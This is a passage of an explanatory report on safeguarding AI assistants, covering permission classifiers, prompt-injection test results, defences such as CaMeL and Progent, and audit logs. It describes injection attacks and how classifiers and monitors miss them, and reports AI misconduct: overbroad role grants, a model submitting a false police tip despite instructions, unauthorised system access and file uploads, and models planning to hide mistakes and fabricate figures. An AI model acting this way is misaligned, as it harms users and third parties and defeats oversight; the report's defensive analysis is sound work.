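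Anthropic's browser extension offers both approaches. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the manual setting in the older side panel first shows a plan listing the websites Claude will visit and what it will do there. The newer panel shows no plan and asks before each action, unless the user allows all actions on a site. Usage data from Claude Code suggest that users may pay more attention to the older design.

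### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach auto mode's classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends any rule that would let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows every Python program. File reads and searches skip the classifier because they change nothing. Most edits inside the project folder also skip it, but edits to certain protected files do not. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to connectors.

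The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks an action, and blocks it if the answer is unclear. Allowed actions run. If an action is blocked, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding whether to allow it. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is needed only occasionally.

Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what an action would actually do and whether the user authorised it. Anything Claude chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked this because the role went far beyond the request.

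To make this judgement, the classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out Claude's explanations, which could persuade the classifier, and tool results, which may contain an attacker's instructions. If a document in the user's Drive contains an instruction to send the lease to a stranger, the classifier doesn't receive the document. It can still compare the user's request to send the lease to Ana with Claude's attempt to email someone else.

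The classifier's input doesn't show where Claude got a piece of information. If the user never gave Ana's address, the input includes the address in the tool call but not the email it came from, so the classifier could have trouble distinguishing Ana's real address from a similar one planted by an attacker.

Anthropic also tested giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it also received Claude's messages and the tool results, it missed more real cases of overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

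When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Users can lift many blocks in the conversation, but they must name the specific target as well as the action. They can also tell Claude not to do something, such as publishing code, and the classifier will enforce that. But the instruction can get lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so a written rule that blocks the action is safer.

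Anthropic's current rules require the classifier to block the deletion of stored data that Claude didn't create and the user didn't name. That should cover a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Reading the file that held the token might not have triggered a check, in which case the classifier would have had to block the deletion request.

### What the classifier gets wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' normal work. It blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of them.

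The second stage also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6 percent of them, but the full system missed 17 percent, or about nine. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

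In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting its history on a shared server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier for Anthropic with simulated attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test published in April, gave auto mode 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Auto mode missed most of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, a far higher share than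 in Anthropic's own tests.

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how much harm each session involved and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

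This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would raise the rate of harm under manual approval even if they reviewed every command carefully. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower in that mode even if it prevented nothing.

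Whether auto mode makes users safer depends on what they would do without it. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. In August, the company still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's argument for making auto mode the default is that most users don't review actions carefully, which the experiment supports.

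Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

### How OpenAI's version differs

OpenAI released a similar feature, called Auto-review, for its coding assistant Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox and needs approval only for actions outside it. With Auto-review, a second AI model decides on those requests instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

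| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer and ran | 713 |
| Went to the reviewer, which refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Went to the reviewer, which refused, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

Without Auto-review, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 99 percent of them, compared with a 97 percent approval rate among people using Claude Code. In a separate test, it refused 90.3 percent of overreaching actions, so a reviewer can approve nearly everything in daily use and still catch most dangerous requests. However, OpenAI created the test cases artificially because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

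According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can read tool results and the messages Codex shows the user, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing information, though it rarely does. In the lease example, such a reviewer could check whether Ana's address came from a genuine email, which Anthropic's classifier can't do. But it could also read an attacker's instructions in that email. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

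The sandbox provides some protection even when the reviewer makes a mistake, because Codex's other actions stay confined. But it doesn't limit what a connector can do in someone's Gmail or Drive. Auto-review checks connector calls only if they would otherwise need the user's approval. Whether they do can depend on the tool's annotations, so calls to a mislabelled tool may not be reviewed.

### Auto mode in the Claude apps

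Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview and advised people to use it in isolated environments. On August 14, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Anthropic has since extended this to its other plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. That rollout was still under way in late November.

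This extends the classifier from programming to email and household files, but the data Anthropic published in August cover only Claude Code. A command that wipes a disk is dangerous for almost anyone, but which of two people named Ana should receive a lease depends on facts that may not appear in the user's request. The 89 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier would catch a message to the wrong person.

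The new default also changes what the connector settings mean. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a guide to the version of Claude that carries out longer tasks, gives these rules:

| Setting for a tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without a check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the classifier flags it | Runs |
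| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

Even in Auto mode, "Needs approval" is safer than "Always allow", which usually skips the classifier's check as well as the user's. Someone who chose "Always allow" to avoid constant prompts may now have less protection and only slightly fewer interruptions than with "Needs approval".

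Anthropic is gradually adding the "Always ask" setting, which suits tools that send email or share files. It applies to one tool at a time, so Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking. The user can cancel it by clicking "Always allow" on a later prompt. If "Always ask" isn't available yet, in Manual mode Claude still asks before using any tool set to "Needs approval". Whatever the settings, Claude needs the user's explicit permission to permanently delete files in Cowork.

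### Predicting what a user would allow

An assistant could also learn what each person tends to permit. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. Participants read about tasks such as planning a trip and decided whether tools could have particular pieces of their data. They could allow or refuse each request once or permanently.

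The researchers then built a system to predict these choices from a person's earlier answers, their background and the answers of similar people. It was right 85.1 percent of the time. For the quarter of requests where it was most confident, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, so an assistant could decide those itself and ask the person about the rest. Accuracy was 66.9 percent without any earlier answers from the person and 77.7 percent with answers about one to four tasks.

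These figures cover only permanent decisions. About 69 percent of those were to share the data, so a system that always approved sharing would have been right slightly more often than the prediction system without earlier answers. The full system would have shared data in 15.2 percent of the cases where people had chosen never to share it, which is a more dangerous mistake than withholding data they had agreed to share.

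The accuracy figures exclude one-time decisions, which matters especially for connectors. In work-related tasks, participants gave one-time answers to 72 percent of requests involving a cloud drive and 62 percent of those involving email. Many people apparently want to decide case by case what an assistant does with their files and messages.

Automated approval could be unsafe even if it predicted a person's choices perfectly, because people often share too much. When participants mistakenly believed that a task required certain data, they agreed to share it nearly four times out of five. An assistant trained on such answers would repeat the mistake. If someone tired of prompts approved 50 of them without reading, the assistant could also learn to approve the next one. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

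## Limits on where data can go after the assistant has read it

The newest models usually ignore hidden instructions, which leaves fewer bad actions for people and classifiers to catch. But they still sometimes follow one, so researchers have designed rules that hold even when the model does. Under these rules, the assistant may read a stranger's document, but software limits what it can send out afterwards.

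### How often hidden instructions still work

In July 2026 a testing company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 indirect prompt injections ten times each on Claude Code and on OpenAI's Codex. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. Anthropic, which commissioned the test, published these results:

| Model | Protection | Successful attacks |
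|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Recent Claude models | No added check | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access, no review | 19.03% |

If the 0.09 percent average covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto-review stopped roughly 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review still did worse than Claude with no check, so the choice of model made more difference in this test than the check did.

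Both assistants used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the tests did not cover the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. They also did not cover a newer version of Auto-review, which OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, but it had refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against any of the models tested.

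*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an attack Rehberger later aimed at Claude Code in auto mode worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample. Even without that result, 0 successes in 720 attempts leaves some doubt, because a true success rate of 0.4 percent would produce no successes in 720 independent attempts about 6 percent of the time. Repeating one scenario ten times also provides less evidence than testing ten separate attacks.

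Other tests give very different figures, sometimes for the same model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a benchmark on which attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time. The figure was 16.5 percent for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 percent of direct injections by the company's automated attacker, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). In a direct injection, the attacker's text arrives in the prompt, whereas the main risk to a connected assistant is text in emails and files.

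Figures for newer models are less complete. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 percent of indirect injections, so nearly 3 percent succeeded. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model is its most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, reports successful attacks on models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

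How often attacks succeed also depends on how the assistant works. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. Opus 5 does better in a browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of 3.7 percent without auto mode and zero across 129 scenarios with it.

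### What a small rate adds up to

An attacker can send 1,000 emails for almost nothing. If each email has an independent 0.09 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9991^1,000, or about 59 percent.

Attempts are independent if the result of one reveals nothing about the next. Published tests of Claude models allow a check on this, because they give the success rate for a single attempt and for many:

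| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than independent ones would have. This is probably because attacks often succeed in some scenarios and never in others, where trying again adds little. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may also contain hidden repeats of the same one.

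The assumption can also fail in the attacker's favour, because an attacker who learns from each failed attempt can improve the next. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers designed attacks around twelve published defences. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but the new attacks succeeded against most of the twelve more than 90 percent of the time.

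At a fixed rate of 0.09 percent, a million malicious emails would hijack 900 assistants on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they aren't, the successes may cluster, because one wording might fail everywhere while another works against many users of the same model. Someone who receives a few such emails a year faces a small risk, but a company with millions of users should expect some attacks to succeed.

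### A plan that a document can't change

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed CaMeL in 2025 to keep data safe even if a model obeys an injected instruction. It builds on an idea of Willison's, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) summarises as dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans the job and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model, which can't call any tools, reads that data instead.

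Suppose a user types "Email the lease in my Drive to ana@example.com and tell her when it ends". The privileged model reads this request and writes a short program, which might look roughly like this:

```python
lease = search_files("lease")
text = read_file_content(lease)
end_date = ask_quarantined_model("When does this lease end?", text)
send_message(to="ana@example.com", body=end_date, attachment=lease)
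```

The plan now contains one email to one address, and the assistant hasn't yet opened a file. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program line by line. When the interpreter fetches the lease, it attaches a label recording where the lease came from and who may read it.

The interpreter then passes the text to the quarantined model to extract the end date. If the lease contains a hidden instruction to email the whole Drive to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for sending email and can't add a step to the program. At worst, it can return a false answer. Any answer it returns gets the same label as the lease, because it came from the lease.

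The interpreter checks the email against a policy before it runs the last line. A sensible policy might let a private file go only to someone the user named or someone who can already open it. The user typed Ana's address, so the email goes out. If the request had said only "Ana" and the quarantined model had found an address in an old message, the label would show that a stranger could have supplied it. The interpreter could then ask the user to confirm the address. Auto mode's classifier lacks this information about where an address came from.

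The attacker can still do some harm. Ana might receive the wrong date, or the wrong file if a stranger has shared a document called "lease". Private information can also escape through the program's choices. Suppose the program sends Ana one of two prepared sentences, depending on whether the lease allows pets. Neither sentence contains text from the lease, but Ana learns whether it allows pets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, shows that information still leaks if labels follow data but not such choices.

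According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper demonstrates two working leaks through side channels in CaMeL itself. Stricter labels can close some of these gaps, but they make more of an assistant's ordinary actions look suspicious. FIDES, a similar system, deliberately does not track secrets that leak through an assistant's choices.

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected assistant, and that it blocked every attack of the kind it is designed to stop. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the small units of text that determine much of the cost of running a model.

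### Rules for each tool call

A developer has to rebuild an assistant to use CaMeL, but *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can be placed between an existing assistant and its tools. The system checks every tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In one Progent example, a user asks the assistant to do whatever a particular email from Alice says. The first rules allow only a search for that email, in which Alice asks for a summary of the inbox on Slack. A model then proposes new rules for reading recent mail and posting to Slack. This update needs approval because it would allow more than before. Once the assistant has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent restricts the posting rule to messages sent to that name, a change that needs no approval.

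One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the assistant to send email, so Progent blocks the call. If the attacker manipulates the model that writes the rules, any update that adds a permission still needs approval. A separate program checks mathematically whether the new rules allow anything the old ones didn't, so the model can't mislabel an expansion as a restriction. Only 6 percent of the updates in the AgentDojo test needed approval.

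Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another benchmark, ASB. The assistant completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. These results come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also found no successful attacks in a separate run of Progent with handwritten rules. In that run, the assistant completed 59.7 percent of the banking tasks and 88.5 percent of the office tasks while under attack.

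Progent's rules check a tool's name and inputs, so they can allow emails only to Ana, but they don't track whether the text came from the lease or from a bank statement. If Ana is the attacker, she could therefore receive text from the bank statement. A user can install Progent between the assistant and its MCP tools without changing the assistant, but it then can't check built-in tools that bypass the MCP connection.

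*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) adds a check on the tool itself before anyone uses it. It compares the tool's description with what the tool does in a trial run, including the files it opens and the connections it makes. After admitting a tool, it checks each call against the current task and what other tools have already done. For example, a weather tool may use the network, but not right after the assistant has read a private file.

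ToolGuardian's admission check correctly classified 88 percent of 16 tools, half of which were malicious. The published scores imply that it missed two malicious tools and blocked no harmless ones, assuming it gave each tool a simple yes or no. When it also examined the source code, it found more dangerous behaviour but rejected more harmless tools. A trial run might have exposed postmark-mcp's blind copies, which did not appear in any description or tool call.

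Ravindran and Deochake designed a small test of 20 tool-use scenarios, and every complete set of rules they tried gave the right decision. The test measures whether the rules allow the right calls. Getting an assistant to finish a long job under those rules is harder.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler guideline for developers. In one session, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties unless someone supervises it:

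- it processes untrusted content;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The list resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property also covers deleting files. Meta describes three ways an email assistant could comply. It could read only messages from trusted senders. It could read everything but send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Or it could have no access to real private data, which is useful for testing but not for managing an inbox.

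A session can also change from one pair of properties to another. An assistant might search the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens private files. An injected instruction from a web page could still distort its answer but couldn't make it send the files anywhere.

Meta gives no benchmark results for the rule, and an assistant can't be scored on it until a developer decides how to enforce it. Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent an assistant's own mistakes. Claude could have had only two of the properties when it deleted Baude's lecture notes, since that job didn't require reading a stranger's text.

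### What strict rules cost

The AgentDojo benchmark makes a fixed plan look more practical than it is. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan after reading something, and introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all do. For example, an assistant may have to log in before it can pay for something, or fetch a one-time code from an email. The instructions for these steps come from outside text, as an attack would, but the user wants the assistant to follow them.

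| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | With CaMeL | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0% | 3.3% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but that result doesn't show whether the assistant could still do useful work. Attacks on Progent succeeded at most 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 38 percent for the unprotected assistants. Progent was worse at choosing permissions when the list of tools was longer, and over a long task it eventually blocked almost every useful tool.

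Li and colleagues told the assistants to finish without asking for confirmation, because those that stopped to ask left many tasks incomplete. The results therefore apply to assistants working unattended. Someone at the computer could approve a login step and let the work continue. The models they tested are also old, though a better model wouldn't help much if the rules forbid the next step.

Many other defences have the same problem as CaMeL and Progent. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that most can't support tasks whose steps depend on what the assistant reads along the way.

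Filters that look for hostile text can interfere with ordinary work just as much. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped every attack in a fixed set, but the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. New attacks designed for the test still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time.

### One rule in an ordinary session

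A Model Context Protocol post about tool annotations quotes a suggestion that an assistant should treat a session as "tainted" once it has read untrusted content. From then on, the assistant would need the user's approval for any action that could send data out. This rule would be simpler than defenses that need a second model or a list of permissions for each task.

If a user connects an assistant to Drive, email and the web, untrusted content includes any message, shared file or web page that someone else wrote. The assistant can send data out through emails, invitations, changes to a file's sharing settings and web searches, whose terms can contain private data.

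| Task | Untrusted content the assistant reads | What happens under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Send the user's own lease to an address they typed | None, if the search returns only the user's files | The assistant sends it |
| Find Ana's address in Gmail and send her the lease | Old emails | One prompt, with the address and the file |
| Summarise unread mail | The mail | No prompt, because nothing goes out |
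| Answer 12 routine emails | The mail | Twelve prompts |
| Compare the deposit with local rents online | The first web page | A prompt before each further search |
| Email a partner a summary of the inbox every Friday | The mail | The summary waits until the user approves it |
| Carry out a colleague's shared to-do list | The list | A prompt for every message or invitation |

The rule would have exposed the image-based data theft in AgentFlayer if it had covered image requests. To stop Miggo's calendar attack, it would have to treat creating an event as sending data whenever other people might be able to see the event. A narrower definition of sending would annoy users less but miss both attacks.

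With email connected, most sessions become tainted almost at once, so under this rule the assistant has to ask the user before sending nearly every message. The single prompt about Ana is reasonable because it shows the user exactly what to check. But twelve prompts for routine replies are likely to lead to the careless approval that Anthropic found in its experiment. The assistant could show all twelve drafts on one page, but the user would still have to read them. The Friday summary loses most of its value if someone has to be there to approve it.

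The assistant could skip the prompt when the user has typed the recipient's full address in the request. This exception would cover most one-off messages, and an injected instruction couldn't change the address. The instruction could still make the assistant add private details to the message, so the exception is safe only if the user trusts the recipient with everything the assistant can read. For example, a landlord could send the user a malicious document and obtain private details in the reply.

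Users may also reduce the risk without new software by making more specific requests, such as "pay this bill" instead of "deal with whatever is in this file". In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests of an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user left the most up to the assistant and 13.9 percent when the user fully specified the request.

The taint label would have to last longer than a single chat. If the assistant saves a memory or creates a document after reading a stranger's email, a later session that uses either one should start as tainted, or an attack like ZombieAgent could get around the rule. Labels can also be wrong from the start. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the chat, the software will normally treat it as the user's own words.

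### Whether trained models are enough

The newest models may already resist attacks well enough for many people. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried a standard attack on two current models in 20 combinations of task and injection, and neither model carried out the attacker's goal, even without a defence. Adding a strict list of allowed actions left the user worse off on that test, because it blocked a legitimate payment to someone new and so reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100 to 80 percent.

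Training also seems to reduce usefulness less than strict rules do. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol became more resistant without refusing more legitimate requests, according to Help Net Security. Auto mode also scans what Claude reads for hostile instructions, so an attacker has to get past both the scanner and the classifier. The Decoder considers the combination strong enough to ask whether Opus 5 has solved the problem in browsers.

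Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools on enforced rules, argue that no amount of training or filtering can guarantee that a model will refuse. They point out that separating commands from data ended SQL injection where detection had failed. CaMeL attempts a similar separation outside the model. Rehberger's successful attack on auto mode supports their main point, because a classifier that had stopped every attack in one test failed against one it hadn't seen.

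An enforced rule guarantees only what it describes. CaMeL won't stop a false summary, and a rule that requires approval depends on the person who gives it. Narisetty and colleagues also concede that nobody has yet tested these systems against the kind of determined attack that broke the twelve earlier defences. Their own test of Progent used a small model and one handwritten attack. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and the attack written to get around it succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. But the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a model.

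The two approaches work well together. In Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8 percent of the time without Progent and 0.5 percent with it. A resistant model rarely proposes a harmful call, so the rule seldom has to block one, but it still applies when the model fails.

How strict the limits are should depend on how much damage one successful attack could do. For summarising mail or drafting replies, a trained model and a classifier are probably enough, and strict rules would mostly get in the way. But these safeguards are not enough for an assistant that can send tax records or medical files to anyone while its owner is asleep, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. The software should let such an assistant send files only to a short list of recipients the owner has chosen. This would rarely inconvenience the owner, since few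 people need to send such files to a new recipient overnight.

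## Logs of what the assistant did and ways to undo it

Even under strict limits, an assistant will sometimes do something its user didn't want, and the user can repair the damage only after noticing it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) includes a case that went unnoticed for more than two months, even though the company keeps transcripts of its models' work.

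### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, during Anthropic's own testing, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about the murder, Claude claimed in the tip form to remember someone matching the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect.

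Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the company acknowledged that these instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. Better wording might not have been enough, because in another test Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, and the model submitted the form anyway because it expected one more confirmation page. A browser tool that could fill in forms but not send them would have prevented both mistakes.

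Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the Philadelphia police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the site's records only after Anthropic contacted them.

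Both organisations therefore had a record of the tip, but nobody had looked at it. The police couldn't have learned from their record that the tip came from an AI, because Claude had left the name and contact fields blank and written as if it were a witness.

Anthropic has found other incidents by going back through old transcripts. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes an earlier review of more than 141,000 records from cybersecurity tests, which uncovered unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that when Anthropic tried its new detection tools on the cases in the October report, they blocked all of them. That is a fairly easy test, since Anthropic already knew what to look for. An ordinary subscriber doesn't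 have the tools or staff to review old transcripts as Anthropic did.

### Files that Copilot read without a log entry

A log also has to be complete. Companies use the log for Microsoft 365 Copilot to check who has opened their documents. In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found that this log sometimes left files out. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that the log normally listed a file when someone asked Copilot to summarise it, but omitted the file if the user asked Copilot not to link to it.

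An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read documents unnoticed. It could also happen by accident, and Korman found the problem while testing something else. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, had reported it to Microsoft a year earlier.

The pattern suggests that Microsoft built the log entry partly from the links in Copilot's answer. If so, a user could change the record by wording a request differently. If the software instead made an entry whenever Copilot opened a file, the record wouldn't depend on what the model wrote afterwards.

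Microsoft finished its fix on 17 August 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and this time the log named the files. Copilot had left file names out of the old logs but hadn't entered false ones, so Heise's *AI assistant* goes too far in calling those logs "falsified" in its headline.

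Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. It argued that customers didn't need to do anything because the fix would reach them automatically. But the fix didn't fill the gaps in older logs. A company investigating a leak from June 2025 needs to know that Copilot may have accessed a file even if the log has no entry for it.

### Whose name appears in the log

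Even a complete log may record the assistant's action as the user's, because Google treats requests made with the user's access token as coming from the user.

Administrators of Google Workspace business accounts can search the Drive audit log. According to Google's reference for the log, when someone adds a file to a folder, the message names the account holder as the actor. A separate field, `originating_app_id`, identifies the app that performed the action, but only by a project ID, which the administrator has to look up to find the app's title. If an assistant deletes a file through a connector, the user's name presumably appears in the message and the assistant's ID in the other field.

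Other programs that act for a user already appear this way. Afi, which makes backup software for Workspace, warns customers that its file downloads look like the user's own in the log, except for the app ID. Google also lets administrators filter activity by OAuth client, the identity under which an app requests access, so a company can list what Claude or ChatGPT did in its employees' Drives if someone knows to search for it.

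Programs can also retrieve a file's history through Google's Drive Activity API. Its categories include an administrator acting on behalf of a user, but that category doesn't describe an assistant using the user's own token.

Microsoft labels Copilot's work more clearly. Korman notes that when Copilot reads a file, the log lists a "CopilotInteraction" instead of the "FileAccessed" event that appears when a person opens it. Korman considers this correct, but an investigator who searches only for "FileAccessed" will miss everything Copilot read.

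An app's ID in the log still doesn't show why the app acted. If a user asks Claude to trash an old lease, Drive's log entry looks the same as it would if an injected instruction had caused the deletion. VentureBeat describes the same limit in the security software that companies run on employees' computers, which can detect a program's actions but not the intent behind them.

Administrators also have to keep up with changes in how the log names events. Tracecat, which makes security automation software, warns that Google has been renaming some events and returns only the new names after August 2026. A saved search for an old name could then find nothing, and an administrator might conclude that nothing had happened.

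### Why the chat isn't a reliable record

The chat can fill some of these gaps because it contains the user's request. But the assistant's closing message is only the model's account of its work and may be incomplete. For example, the coding assistant that installed a deprecated server never mentioned the warning it had received.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether its models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that stop them from completing a task. The company has seen related behaviour in training. During long jobs, a model writes summaries for itself so it can continue later, and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reports that some of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries included instructions to hide mistakes. In one case the model hadn't found the historical data it needed, so it proposed making up plausible figures and telling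 the user only if asked.

OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15 percent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27 percent while training GPT-6 Astra. These rates don't show how often ChatGPT misleads its users, but they are a good reason not to rely on a model to report its own mistakes.

In two other cases, OpenAI's models uploaded files to public websites without authorisation. One model uploaded a photograph to use an outside image search, which then failed. A person who was told only that the search had failed would have had little reason to suspect that the photograph was now online.

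### What a useful record contains

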